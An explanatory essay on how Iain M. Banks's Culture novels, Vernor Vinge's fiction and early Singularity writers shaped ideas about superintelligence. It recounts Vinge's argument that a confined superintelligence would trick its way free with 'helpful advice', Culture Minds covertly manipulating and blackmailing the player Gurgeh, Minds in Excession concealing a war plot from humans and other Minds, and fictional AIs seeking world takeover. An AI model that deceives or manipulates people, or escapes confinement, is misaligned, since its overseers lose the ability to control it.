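# How the Culture novels and other science fiction shaped expectations of the Singularity

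## What is the Singularity, and who first wrote about it?

The Singularity is the point at which people create minds smarter than their own and the future becomes hard or impossible for humans to predict. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in the early 1980s, and for the next two decades a small circle of enthusiasts argued about it in magazines and on mailing lists. They had no such machine to study, but from the late 1980s novels gave them the most detailed pictures available of daily life beside machines far cleverer than people. The best known is the Culture, an interstellar society of humanoids and AIs in the books of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, where kind and very capable machines called Minds run the ships and habitats. Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* was as widely read as the Culture books and much darker.

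A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. A post-scarcity society can make so much with so little labour that goods need no price. The two ideas often appear together because a superintelligence should be good at making things, but either could exist without the other. Highly productive factories run by machines of limited intelligence might be enough to end scarcity, and a superintelligence might not want to share what it made.

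### Good's intelligence explosion

The reasoning behind the Singularity is older than the word. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. In several papers over the following years, the British statistician I. J. Good worked out the mechanism that later writers adopted.

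In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that somebody had built a machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. This might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

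Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers might build a machine that could design a better one. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and with a little more, a baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also thought the machines would have to give useful political and economic advice, if only to make up for the unemployment they had caused.

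*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the most widely quoted version of the idea. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

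Good answered two objections. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could keep improving itself instead. A speaker on British television had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, doubling the budget would probably get them an ultraintelligent one.

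That last step is a guess, and Good offered no evidence for it. The main argument also has a gap. Even if a machine can improve on the best human design, later improvements may not come as easily, and if each is harder than the last, the "explosion" might take decades or stop. Good had admitted in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubted that it did. His dates were wrong. In 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century. But the argument does not depend on the dates.

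Good was also unsure whether the result would be welcome. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good proposed valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". He complained that hardly anyone made his central point outside science fiction, and added that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Theorists were therefore borrowing from fiction well before the Singularity became a topic of discussion.

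### Vinge's forecast

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the term "singularity" in his own sense on a panel at the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The earliest printed use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is from a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, where he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

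*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, became the standard statement of the idea. Vinge opened the essay by predicting that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

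He saw four ways it might come about:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with the people using it, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

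All but the biological route depended on better computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his dates largely on that trend. He called the routes that build on people Intelligence Amplification, and thought they would probably be easier than building an AI from scratch. He had also hoped they would be safer, but by the end of the essay he was not so sure, because an amplified human would still be shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might be much more benign.

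Vinge's argument that the human era would end was about speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this far faster still would leave humans roughly as far behind as humans have left the animals. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing part, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Human extinction was one possible result, but by the "end" Vinge mainly meant a loss of position, in which people might survive but not matter very much.

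Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity. Every advance in automation brings such an advantage in business, war and even art that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He also doubted that the machine could be confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, who over some years of their own time would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would set them free. He thought that building in rules, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, would make a machine less capable than unrestricted versions, which competition would favour. Still, he found Asimov's dream wonderful, because if it came true, people would live in a universe they never really understood, "but filled with benevolent gods". Banks had been publishing novels about a similar universe since 1987, but the essay's source list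 omits him, though it includes novels by Olaf Stapledon, Frank Herbert and Greg Bear.

The claim about unpredictability is harder to interpret. Vinge called the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". If he meant all of them, nobody could have a reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another, because nobody could predict where either would lead. Yet he also compared humanity to someone starting an avalanche, with some freedom to set the initial conditions, and predicted minds that copy themselves, merge, and communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, so he must have thought some things were foreseeable. The milder reading, that people can guess the outline but will get most of the detail wrong, is easier to defend, and it still allows novelists to speculate about what follows.

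Vinge was less certain of this than his opening lines suggest. In the essay, he also describes how the Singularity might fail to arrive, for instance if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than computer scientists supposed and hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s. In a 1997 interview, he called the Singularity "simply one of the more plausible scenarios". The philosopher Max More reprinted part of that interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, after Vinge's death in March 2024. Vinge's own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" The period in which he expected the Singularity ends in about four years.

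### The trouble for novelists

Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to stay within known science, ran into the problem early. In the *Omni* piece, Vinge wrote that the Singularity already troubled some of them because it made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. He said that to set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to delay progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. Ten years later he described these writers as facing "an opaque wall across the future".

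Part of the difficulty is that authors cannot write characters cleverer than themselves. They can fake this by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in half a second, or by setting a puzzle whose answer they already know. This works fairly well for what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running very fast, but not for strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

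In the 1997 interview he used another animal analogy. He said that if Mark Twain were brought forward to 1997, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but you could never explain it to a goldfish. By this analogy, a novelist who sets a book after the Singularity is writing about a world that no one today could understand.

Writers needed a world that human readers could follow and human-level characters could act in. Vinge told Blaschke about a few excuses they used to get one: a disaster big enough to set technology back, superhuman minds that stay offstage or under some restraint, or his own device in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a galaxy divided into zones that limit how far progress can go. Banks was bolder and put his Minds on the page, chatting with the humanoids. Anyone who reads such a book as a forecast has to ask which parts the author thought likely and which the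 plot required.

### The extropians, SL4 and Yudkowsky

Most of the people who first took up the Singularity as a cause were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. The extropians were a largely libertarian group of transhumanists based in California. Their magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988 and their e-mail list in 1991, according to *Extropy Institute information* by More (1997), the institute's president and the magazine's editor. The list became an early home of Singularity debate. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the *Observer*, introduced British readers to "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to live for ever and privatise the oceans.

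More (1996) set out the Extropians' creed in *The Extropian Principles*, which called for reason, self-improvement and "dynamic optimism", and preferred free markets to any central control by experts. He wrote that "some of us" expected a Singularity, which he described as a time of change too fast and too radical to see past. He did not mention superhuman minds, and he warned against treating progress as a gift from superior forces. Readers with those views would find it hard to admire a society without money in which benevolent machines look after everybody.

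Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American born in 1979, came from this world. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when he was seventeen. In *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, Yudkowsky (1999) introduced himself to a mailing list in June 1999 as a "scary futurological extremist". About a year later he published *The Plan to Singularity*, in which he said he intended to spend his life trying to bring about the Singularity. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There he came to focus mainly on what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence deliberately designed to be good for people.

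SL4 was Yudkowsky's mailing list, and its first message went out in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for futuristic ideas. Yudkowsky explained in one message that the scale was meant to measure which ideas a person could accept calmly, though everyone seemed to use it for the ideas that fascinated them. From late 2006 he wrote mainly on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 his posts there became the initial content of a new site, LessWrong.

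### Main works, 1981 to 2008

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Vinge, *True Names*, a novella about cyberspace |
| January 1983 | Vinge, "First Word" in *Omni*, his first piece in print on the Singularity |
| 1986 | Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime*, a novel |
| 1987 | Banks, *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel |
| April 1989 | Marc Stiegler, "The Gentle Seduction", a story that uses the word "Singularity" |
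| 1992 | Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* |
| March 1993 | Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* |
| 1994 | Banks, "A Few Notes on the Culture", an essay first posted to an online newsgroup |
| 1996 | Banks, *Excession*, a Culture novel with Minds as main characters |
| November 1996 | Yudkowsky, "Staring into the Singularity" |
| 1997 | Greg Egan, *Diaspora*, a novel about minds that live as software |
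| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 2005 | Charles Stross, *Accelerando*, a novel that follows one family through a Singularity |
| October 2007 | Yudkowsky, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", a post on Overcoming Bias |
| December 2008 | Yudkowsky, "Amputation of Destiny", a post on Overcoming Bias about the Culture |

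## How does the Culture work, and why are its Minds kind?

Banks invented the Culture in 1974, when he was 20 and drafting *Use of Weapons*. Its hero, Zakalwe, is a ruthless and very able soldier, and Banks wanted him to be working for people who were clearly in the right. "The Culture grew around that requirement", he said in Publishers Weekly's *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012). Banks was also responding to other science fiction. In a 2010 email interview, he told Roberts (2014) that he had found British science fiction mostly gloomy and American science fiction too right-wing, and that he wanted to combine British thoughtfulness with American energy.

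He published ten Culture books before his death in 2013.

| Year | Book | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | *Consider Phlebas* | A shape-shifter working for the Culture's enemies hunts a stranded Mind |
| 1988 | *The Player of Games* | The Culture sends its best game player to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers by a game |
| 1990 | *Use of Weapons* | Zakalwe takes on another war for the Culture, while alternate chapters go back through his past |
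| 1991 | *The State of the Art* | In the title novella of this collection, a Culture ship visits Earth in 1977 and leaves it alone |
| 1996 | *Excession* | Some Minds use the arrival of an inexplicable object to provoke a war with a sadistic species |
| 1998 | *Inversions* | A doctor and a bodyguard, both probably from the Culture, serve two rulers on a backward planet |
| 2000 | *Look to Windward* | A soldier comes to destroy a Mind in revenge for a civil war that the Culture caused |
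| 2008 | *Matter* | A king's daughter, now a Culture agent, goes home after her father's death |
| 2010 | *Surface Detail* | Civilisations fight a war in virtual reality over whether to abolish digital hells |
| 2012 | *The Hydrogen Sonata* | A people as old as the Culture prepares to leave the physical universe |

Most of the action in the novels takes place at the edges of the Culture or outside it. Banks explained in *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011) that trillions of people having a brilliant, guilt-free time would be boring to write and read about. The best source on how the Culture ordinarily runs is his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994). His friend and fellow novelist Ken MacLeod posted it for him on 10 August 1994 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

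### An economy without money

The Culture has about thirty trillion people, spread thinly through the galaxy. Seven or eight humanoid species formed it about nine thousand years before the stories. It has no money, and nobody needs to work. Machines do the manufacturing, and any job can be given to a machine well below the level at which it might be conscious. People today would find the computer that runs a Culture factory stunningly sophisticated, but the Culture's AIs regard it as a glorified calculator, no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. When a job needs intelligent supervision, the humans or AIs who do it treat it much like a hobby.

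The rule has a political purpose as well as a moral one. If factories needed conscious machines, the humans' comfort would depend on forced labour, and the AIs would have a grievance.

Banks did not think that plenty alone would produce such a society. He wrote in the essay that a planned economy could be both more productive and more moral than a market, and admitted that this was a very unfashionable opinion. He compared the market to evolution, a process of trying everything and keeping what works, but objected that it makes no distinction between leaving matter unused and letting conscious beings suffer. He thought planned economies on Earth had failed because citizens had no continual say in setting the goals. He told Roberts that he pretty much despised American Libertarianism, and described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". His politics were very different from those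 of the extropians and of some of the company founders who now like his books.

The essay also gives a theory of how such a society could arise. On a planet, a state can surround a rebellious district and starve it out. A ship or space habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient, so it can leave, and a government that attacks it will probably destroy what it wanted to keep. The people on board depend on one another and on the same life-support machinery, which Banks thought would push them towards sharing. He summed this up as "socialism within, anarchy without", and believed it would happen in the long run whatever kind of society had launched the ships.

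The opposite could easily happen, because people who rely on a machine for their air are easy to coerce, and whoever controls the machine may prefer that. Banks conceded part of this when he called the break with the old powers the most vulnerable point in the Culture's history and supposed that the rebels had lost at least once before they won.

### Manners, votes and slap-drones

The Culture has no laws in the ordinary sense. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties, and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. The worst offence is murder, which Banks defined as irretrievable brain death or, for an AI, total loss of personality. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never do it again. People have little reason to steal because anyone can have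 anything. Those who crave power mostly end up playing elaborate games in virtual reality.

Anyone can propose a vote on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. On local questions, everyone the result might reasonably affect can vote. The Culture even voted on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a religious warrior species, and a minority that voted against the war broke away and stayed neutral.

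People in the Culture vote, but the machine in charge of their habitat usually carries out the decisions, with a few humans acting as liaison officers. Voters on a ship have even less power, because the ship is a person with its own will. Banks wrote only that the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when guests ask for a detour. Privacy also depends on the Minds' goodwill. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the Mind in charge monitors every inhabitant, and although citizens can tell it to stop, it only "appears" that it does. Citizens have a great deal of freedom, but they could not enforce it against a Mind that changed its view.

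### What it is like to live there

Few people live on planets. Most live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star. Land and sea cover the inner surface, and the ring's spin provides gravity and a cycle of day and night. Banks calculated that the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface and room for perhaps 50 billion people. The factories and fast transport are underneath, so the surface can look like countryside. Millions of people live on the largest ships.

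Humans in the Culture normally live for 350 to 400 years, and for about three centuries they have the body of someone in their mid-twenties. Most then die by custom, since they think it bad manners to pretend that dying is unnatural. Others choose biological immortality, have an AI take on a copy of their personality, or go into storage until something interesting happens. Almost everyone can switch off pain, and most have "drug glands", which release mood-altering chemicals into the blood on command, with no side effects or addiction. People can also change sex over about a year, just by wanting to.

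Banks admitted that this was partly wish-fulfilment, but he also gave some of it a practical function. If the Culture treated one sex better than the other, more people would change to the favoured sex, and the imbalance would reveal the unfairness. If most people chose to spend most of their time drugged, that would be a sign that reality needed improving. A society without laws needs some way to detect its mistakes, and these are two of the few that do not depend on the Minds.

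### What Minds do

A Mind is to its ship what a brain is to a body. The ship has no captain, and Banks told Conyers that a human giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about. An Orbital's Mind usually sits in a station called the Hub, at the centre of the ring. It runs transport, manufacturing, communications and traffic control, and answers anyone's questions. Below the Minds are the drones, floating robots that are usually a little cleverer than humans and have the same rights.

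The Minds don't need any of the humans on board. In both the essay and the Conyers interview, Banks described the humans' position as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". This is close to Yudkowsky's later complaint that the Minds leave people with nothing important to do.

Other AIs design each new Mind within broad limits and then let it develop a character of its own. A few AIs end up with personality problems, and the Culture lets these choose between cooperating in their own redesign, accepting a smaller role, and going into supervised exile. Others are merely odd. In *Excession*, Minds amuse themselves by exploring imaginary universes, and some become so absorbed that they lose interest in the real one.

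### Why the Minds are kind

Banks never gave a single explanation. He gave several, over about twenty years, and they do not all fit together.

The essay gives the most exact account of how Culture AIs are designed. Banks wrote that they "are designed to want to live", to want experience and understanding, and to find existence and their own thoughts "in some way rewarding, even enjoyable". Readers who remember the Minds as machines built to enjoy life are right, but Banks did not include kindness in this list. A machine that loved life and wanted to understand everything might take no interest in humans, or might find them interesting the way a biologist finds mice interesting.

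*Look to Windward* partly explains why the Minds are kind. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) describes a long passage in the novel about the art of building AIs. According to the passage, AIs always carry the core traits and assumptions of the society that made them, however far their thinking goes beyond it. By this reasoning, the Culture's Minds are considerate because the people and machines that built them were, and a cruel society would build cruel Minds.

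In the novel, when engineers try to leave out all such bias, the resulting "perfect AI" always Sublimes at once, leaving the physical universe for a higher form of existence. A participant in *LOOK TO WINDWARD discussion (The Culture group read)*, an online reading group, picked out the same claim, which supports the reviewer's recollection. Banks was vague in most of the books about where the Sublimed go. In a 2010 interview, given while *Surface Detail* was coming out and reprinted by the science-fiction magazine SFX as *From The Archives*, he said he had settled on the tiny hidden dimensions of string theory. Whole civilisations usually Sublime eventually, but the Culture refuses to, and takes the behaviour of perfect AIs almost as a personal insult.

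In the novels, a mind with nothing of its makers in it leaves the galaxy, showing neither kindness nor hostility. This is convenient for a novelist because it rids the galaxy of every superintelligence that nobody has civilised, but Banks gave no reason why such a mind would leave rather than stay and take what it wants.

Banks argued in the essay that AIs would not take everything. A self-copying machine could turn the whole universe into copies of itself, but he asked where the fun would be in that. He thought interest comes from the unknown, so any self-respecting AI would be horrified by a universe that was the same everywhere. In his view, only humans found such machines frightening, because they half understood the obsession. The argument applies only to AIs that can get bored. The Culture's AIs can, because their designers gave them a taste for experience, but a machine without that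 taste would not have this reason to stop copying itself.

The Minds' circumstances also help explain their kindness. They have no need to rob or enslave anyone, since simple machines do the work. They have rights and votes, and their ancestors struggled to survive in space alongside the humans'. Banks told Conyers that looking after people in a way gives the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". The Minds also watch one another's conduct. In *Excession*, a ship that reads people's minds without permission becomes an outcast, and the other Minds refuse to use its proper name.

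The boldest reason for the Minds' kindness comes late in the series, in *The Hydrogen Sonata*. According to its "Argument of Increasing Decency", cruelty goes with stupidity, while intelligence brings imagination and empathy, and so better behaviour. In his December 2012 reply to a group of critics, *The Hydrogen Sonata Forum* (Banks, 2012), Banks wrote that he personally believed this. If he was right, any sufficiently intelligent mind would become kind without being designed to be.

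This is hard to reconcile with *Look to Windward*. Perfect AIs should be at least as clever as the Culture's own, yet they Sublime at the first opportunity, which Banks told Roberts was "ultimately" a selfish act. One possibility is that intelligence stops a mind from being cruel but does not make it helpful. The Minds' daily care for billions of people would then still have to come from how other Minds made them.

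### The missing first Minds

If Minds are kind because kind Minds design them, someone else must have made the first. Banks wrote that AIs had designed the Culture's AIs for "virtually all" of its history, so humans must have designed the earliest ones. He never told that story. In the essay, he says that the Culture's formation was harder and more troubled than its later manner would suggest, but that the tale is too complicated to go into.

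Banks had probably not worked out how the Culture came to combine such power with such decency. When Roberts asked how much conflict there was in the Culture's history, he replied: "A lot, probably. I've never worked it out." He told SFX that he might find it hard to write a novel set very far back, because he would not know what technology to leave out. A year later he told Conyers that he had so far resisted the urge to explain how the Culture got that way.

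Banks came closest to an answer in a passing remark in the essay. Real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with humans, he wrote, but if they did not, it was "quite possible" that they would agree to help, and the design of their software "may be amenable to optimization in this regard". He does not explain how the first builders chose what their machines should want, how they checked the result in machines cleverer than themselves, or why those wants survived once the machines began to design their successors. Good had stressed the choice of aims in 1959, but the novels begin thousands of years after somebody has chosen them successfully.

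The Culture can make misfits accept redesign or supervised exile because it has many well-behaved Minds to insist on it. That approach also would have failed if the first Mind had turned out badly, because nobody would have been strong enough to enforce it.

*The Culture novels as a dystopia*, an essay by a sceptical reader, argues that the Culture must have locked in the values of whichever Minds were present at its founding, which would explain why it refuses to Sublime. Nothing in the books confirms this theory, but it fits the description in *Look to Windward* of AIs taking after their makers. If it is correct, everyone in the Culture is living with decisions that a few engineers made nine thousand years earlier.

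### Horza, Contact and Special Circumstances

Banks put doubts about the Culture into the books from the start. The hero of *Consider Phlebas*, a shape-shifter named Horza, sides with the Idirans in their war against the Culture. He doesn't share their religion or much like them, but he thinks they are at least on the side of biological life, whereas the Culture's people let machines rule them and have become "an evolutionary dead end". The novel does not support his view. An Idiran mortally wounds him, and the Mind he was hunting later takes his name as its own. But according to an appendix, the war killed more than 850 billion, and the Culture, which was in no danger of conquest, joined in largely to justify its own way of life.

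Banks told io9, a science-fiction website, that he used sceptics and defectors to create tension and stop the books getting preachy. Horza is there partly for those reasons.

The more serious doubts concern the Culture's foreign policy. Its Contact section finds and studies other civilisations, and sometimes interferes with them. Contact's secret service, Special Circumstances, uses blackmail and bribery and hires people like Zakalwe. The Culture interferes because its citizens want to be of use. In the Conyers interview, Banks called such interference the main thing the Culture does outside its own society.

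The Culture uses statistics to defend interfering in other civilisations. In his 2012 reply, Banks explained that it leaves some civilisations, including Earth's, completely alone as a control group, and compares how they turn out with how the others do. It needs about ten thousand years of data to be reasonably sure of the long-term effects, and the results were "only now starting to trickle in". By then it had been interfering for most of nine thousand years, so it adopted the policy well before it had the best evidence for it.

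*Look to Windward* is about an intervention that went wrong. The Chelgrians had lived under a harsh caste system for thousands of years. The Culture manipulated their politics until a low-caste candidate won high office and began reforms. The lower castes then gained control of the army and took revenge, and five billion people died before the Culture admitted what it had done. Banks told Roberts that this only proved nobody gets it right every time, and that the lesson would make later interventions more cautious. According to the 2013 review of the novel, condemning an intervention that kills billions is too easy, and the harder question is whether the Culture has any right to interfere when everything goes to plan. A control group cannot settle that question, because it can show that people end up better off by the Culture's measures, but not that they would have agreed to the interference.

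Banks himself was ambivalent about the work. He told Roberts it was "dirty but justified", but in the SFX interview the same year he said he did not accept that people ever have to do bad things to achieve good ones. He brought up the men who ran the gulags, and said he wished the Culture lived up to the principle better.

### How the Minds steer Gurgeh

*The Player of Games* shows how the Minds can get their way with one of their own citizens without giving him an order.

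Jernau Gurgeh, the Culture's most celebrated game player, is bored. His acquaintance Mawhrin-Skel is a bad-tempered drone that Special Circumstances apparently built and then rejected as too violent. During a match against a talented young player, Gurgeh sees a chance of a perfect win that nobody in the Culture has ever achieved. He accepts the drone's offer to tell him where her hidden pieces are, but still fails to get the perfect win. Mawhrin-Skel has recorded everything and threatens to ruin his reputation unless he uses his influence with Contact to get it reinstated.

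Contact would like Gurgeh to travel to the Empire of Azad and play the enormously complicated game it uses to fill its offices. The winner becomes emperor. The journey alone takes about two years. Gurgeh would probably have refused, but now he needs a favour, so he agrees. A ship teaches him the game on the way, and a fussy little drone, Flere-Imsaho, goes with him as a guide.

Gurgeh does far better than the Azadians expect. When he is losing an important match, Flere-Imsaho takes him through the slums of the capital, then shows him the secret broadcasts of torture that the ruling class watches for pleasure. He goes back and wins. In the final he realizes that he is playing as the Culture would and the emperor is playing as the Empire would. When the emperor sees that he is beaten, he starts a massacre and fires at Gurgeh. Flere-Imsaho's force field reflects the shot and kills him. The Empire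 begins to collapse. The drone then tells Gurgeh that this was the aim all along, and that Special Circumstances has used him.

On the last page, the narrator signs its name, revealing that Flere-Imsaho and Mawhrin-Skel are the same drone. Special Circumstances had arranged the temptation and the blackmail as well as the job, without telling Gurgeh.

Banks wrote in the essay that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, and Gurgeh's story fits that in a narrow sense, since he chose to cheat and chose to go. But the Minds knew him well enough to predict both choices, and they controlled what he knew when he made them, so he was only as free as a weak player is against a strong one. He comes home safe and a vicious regime has fallen, but he never learns how it all began.

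Some Minds in *Excession* go further. They conspire to trick a whole species into a war so that the Culture can reform it by force, and they hide the plan from both humans and other Minds. Other Minds eventually catch them. The conspirators still mean well by the Culture's own citizens, and Banks never wrote a novel in which the Minds as a group turn against their people.

### Was the Culture a hope or a forecast?

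Banks would have liked to live in the Culture. In a CNN interview that a blogger copied out in *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008), he called it "my secular heaven" and his personal utopia. But he said in SFX's *INTERVIEW Iain M Banks, Part One* that it was "vanishingly unlikely" that a galactic civilisation would even exist, let alone resemble the Culture. He told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint". The books were a way of thinking about how people might behave if scarcity ever ended.

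His doubts were mainly about humans. He told Roberts that the Culture was "the place we might hope to get to" once people had got over their stupidities, then added "Maybe". He suspected that people were too xenophobic and too quick to turn to violence to get there without first changing their own genes. He said that if he were betting, he would side with the cynics. But he thought humanity might reach utopia by accident, perhaps by inventing AIs "smarter and more decent than we are".

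Banks was much more confident about the machines themselves, and he did mean this part as a forecast. His essay calls AI "probably inevitable", provided humanity does not destroy itself first, and he repeated this in 2010. His belief that the AIs would be friendly was more of a hunch, and he liked to put the burden of proof on those who disagreed. *World Simulations*, an essay on his fiction, quotes him mocking the assumption that a new AI would immediately set about killing the "puny humans", and asking, "Have you done the experiments?"

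Banks had not done them either, and he did not follow the argument closely. He told Roberts that he was "not terribly interested" in the scientific debates about AI, and that discussing what AIs would be like was probably worthwhile as preparation but premature. He had read *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would overtake people. It impressed him, but he could not recall it changing his mind about anything.

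## What does A Fire Upon the Deep say about superintelligence?

Unlike Banks, Vinge was closely involved in the debate about superintelligence, and through the 1980s he looked for a way to put the Singularity into a novel. *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out in 1992, a year before his essay on the Singularity, and shared the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. The novel calls its superintelligent beings Powers. Most of them ignore people, but the one that drives the plot enslaves them, and the weapon that stops it ruins a vast number of innocent civilisations.

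### True Names and Marooned in Realtime

Vinge had made two earlier attempts. The novella *True Names* (1981) established his reputation, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In it, hackers meet in a virtual world that looks like a fantasy story and hide their real names, because anyone who learns one gains power over its owner. One member of the group, the Mailman, is trying to take over the world and communicates only through messages that arrive after a long delay. To match him, two of the others seize so much of the world's computing power that for a while they can think and perceive far beyond any human. They give it up after they win. The Mailman turns out to be a security program that government researchers had left running. It had grown by itself over the years, and it needed the delays because it could not imitate a person quickly enough. At the end, one of the two hackers,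 an old woman in failing health, is gradually moving her mind into the network and expects to outlive her body.

This is the most hopeful of the three stories. The dangerous machine loses, and the people who become superhuman remain decent.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is set long after the Singularity, but Vinge left out the event itself. His characters missed it because they were inside "bobbles", fields in which no time passes. When they come out, Earth is empty. Everyone else disappeared during the twenty-third century, and nobody has come back. Tens of millions of years later, a few hundred survivors gather to restart civilisation, and a detective among them investigates a murder. Some of them believe that humanity turned into something greater, while others suspect that something killed everyone. SF Encyclopedia compares this Earth to "an abandoned playground" that an evolving humanity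 has left behind, but Vinge never settles what happened.

### The Zones of Thought

Vinge could not keep setting novels on an empty Earth, so he changed the laws of physics to get ordinary people and superintelligences into the same story. He divided the galaxy into four regions, the Zones of Thought, each with a limit on how intelligent anything in it can be. He first tried the idea in the 1988 story "The Blabber", according to Alan Brown's review *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again* (2017).

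| Zone | Where it is | What can exist there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galaxy's core | Almost no intelligence of any kind |
| Slow Zone | Outside the Depths; includes Earth | Human-level minds, but no conscious machines and nothing faster than light |
| Beyond | Farther out, and well above and below the disc | Faster-than-light travel, and machines about as intelligent as people |
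| Transcend | The outer edge and the dark between galaxies | Superintelligence |

The limits affect machines more than people. Someone from the Slow Zone can be as clever as anyone in the Beyond, and only the Depths make people stupid. Pham Nuwen, a trader from the Slow Zone and one of the novel's main characters, once joined a fleet of twenty ships that set out for the core, expecting to find the oldest and most advanced civilisations there. After a thousand years they reached the edge of the Depths. The ships lost touch with one another, and Pham remembers his crew staggering around "at about IQ 60". He thinks he probably killed them all by fiddling with the life support.

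People in the Slow Zone don't know that they live in a zone. The review *A Finite Future* (2011) points out that to the characters in the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), it is simply the universe. This premise would explain why people on Earth see no superintelligences in the sky.

Readers understood that the Zones were a plot device. Hal Finney (1997) counted the book among his favourites in *A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, a message to the extropians' mailing list. In a follow-up, he called the Zones "just the one impossibility we have to swallow to enjoy the story".

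Humans in Vinge's galaxy are safe because the Zones keep superintelligences from functioning anywhere near them, whereas people in the Culture are safe because the Minds wish them well. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian who works in the Beyond, tells Pham that the Zones are "a natural protection", and that without them minds like theirs would probably not exist. As far as anyone knows, the real universe has no Zones, so a reader who treats the novel as a forecast has to leave out its human characters' only protection.

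### How the researchers woke the Blight

Vinge (1992) opens the novel with a party of "archaeologist programmers" from Straumli Realm, a human colony near the top of the Beyond. They have found a data archive in the lowest part of the Transcend that dropped off every network about five billion years ago. They bring their families and set up a school. They expect to stay one to five years, learn "a secret or two" that will make Straum rich, and then sell the location.

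The researchers believe they are being careful. Their laboratory is more than a hundred light-years from Straum, and they have brought their own computers, which they know to be clean. They think the archive is only a library, with nothing alive or running in it, and they joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb.

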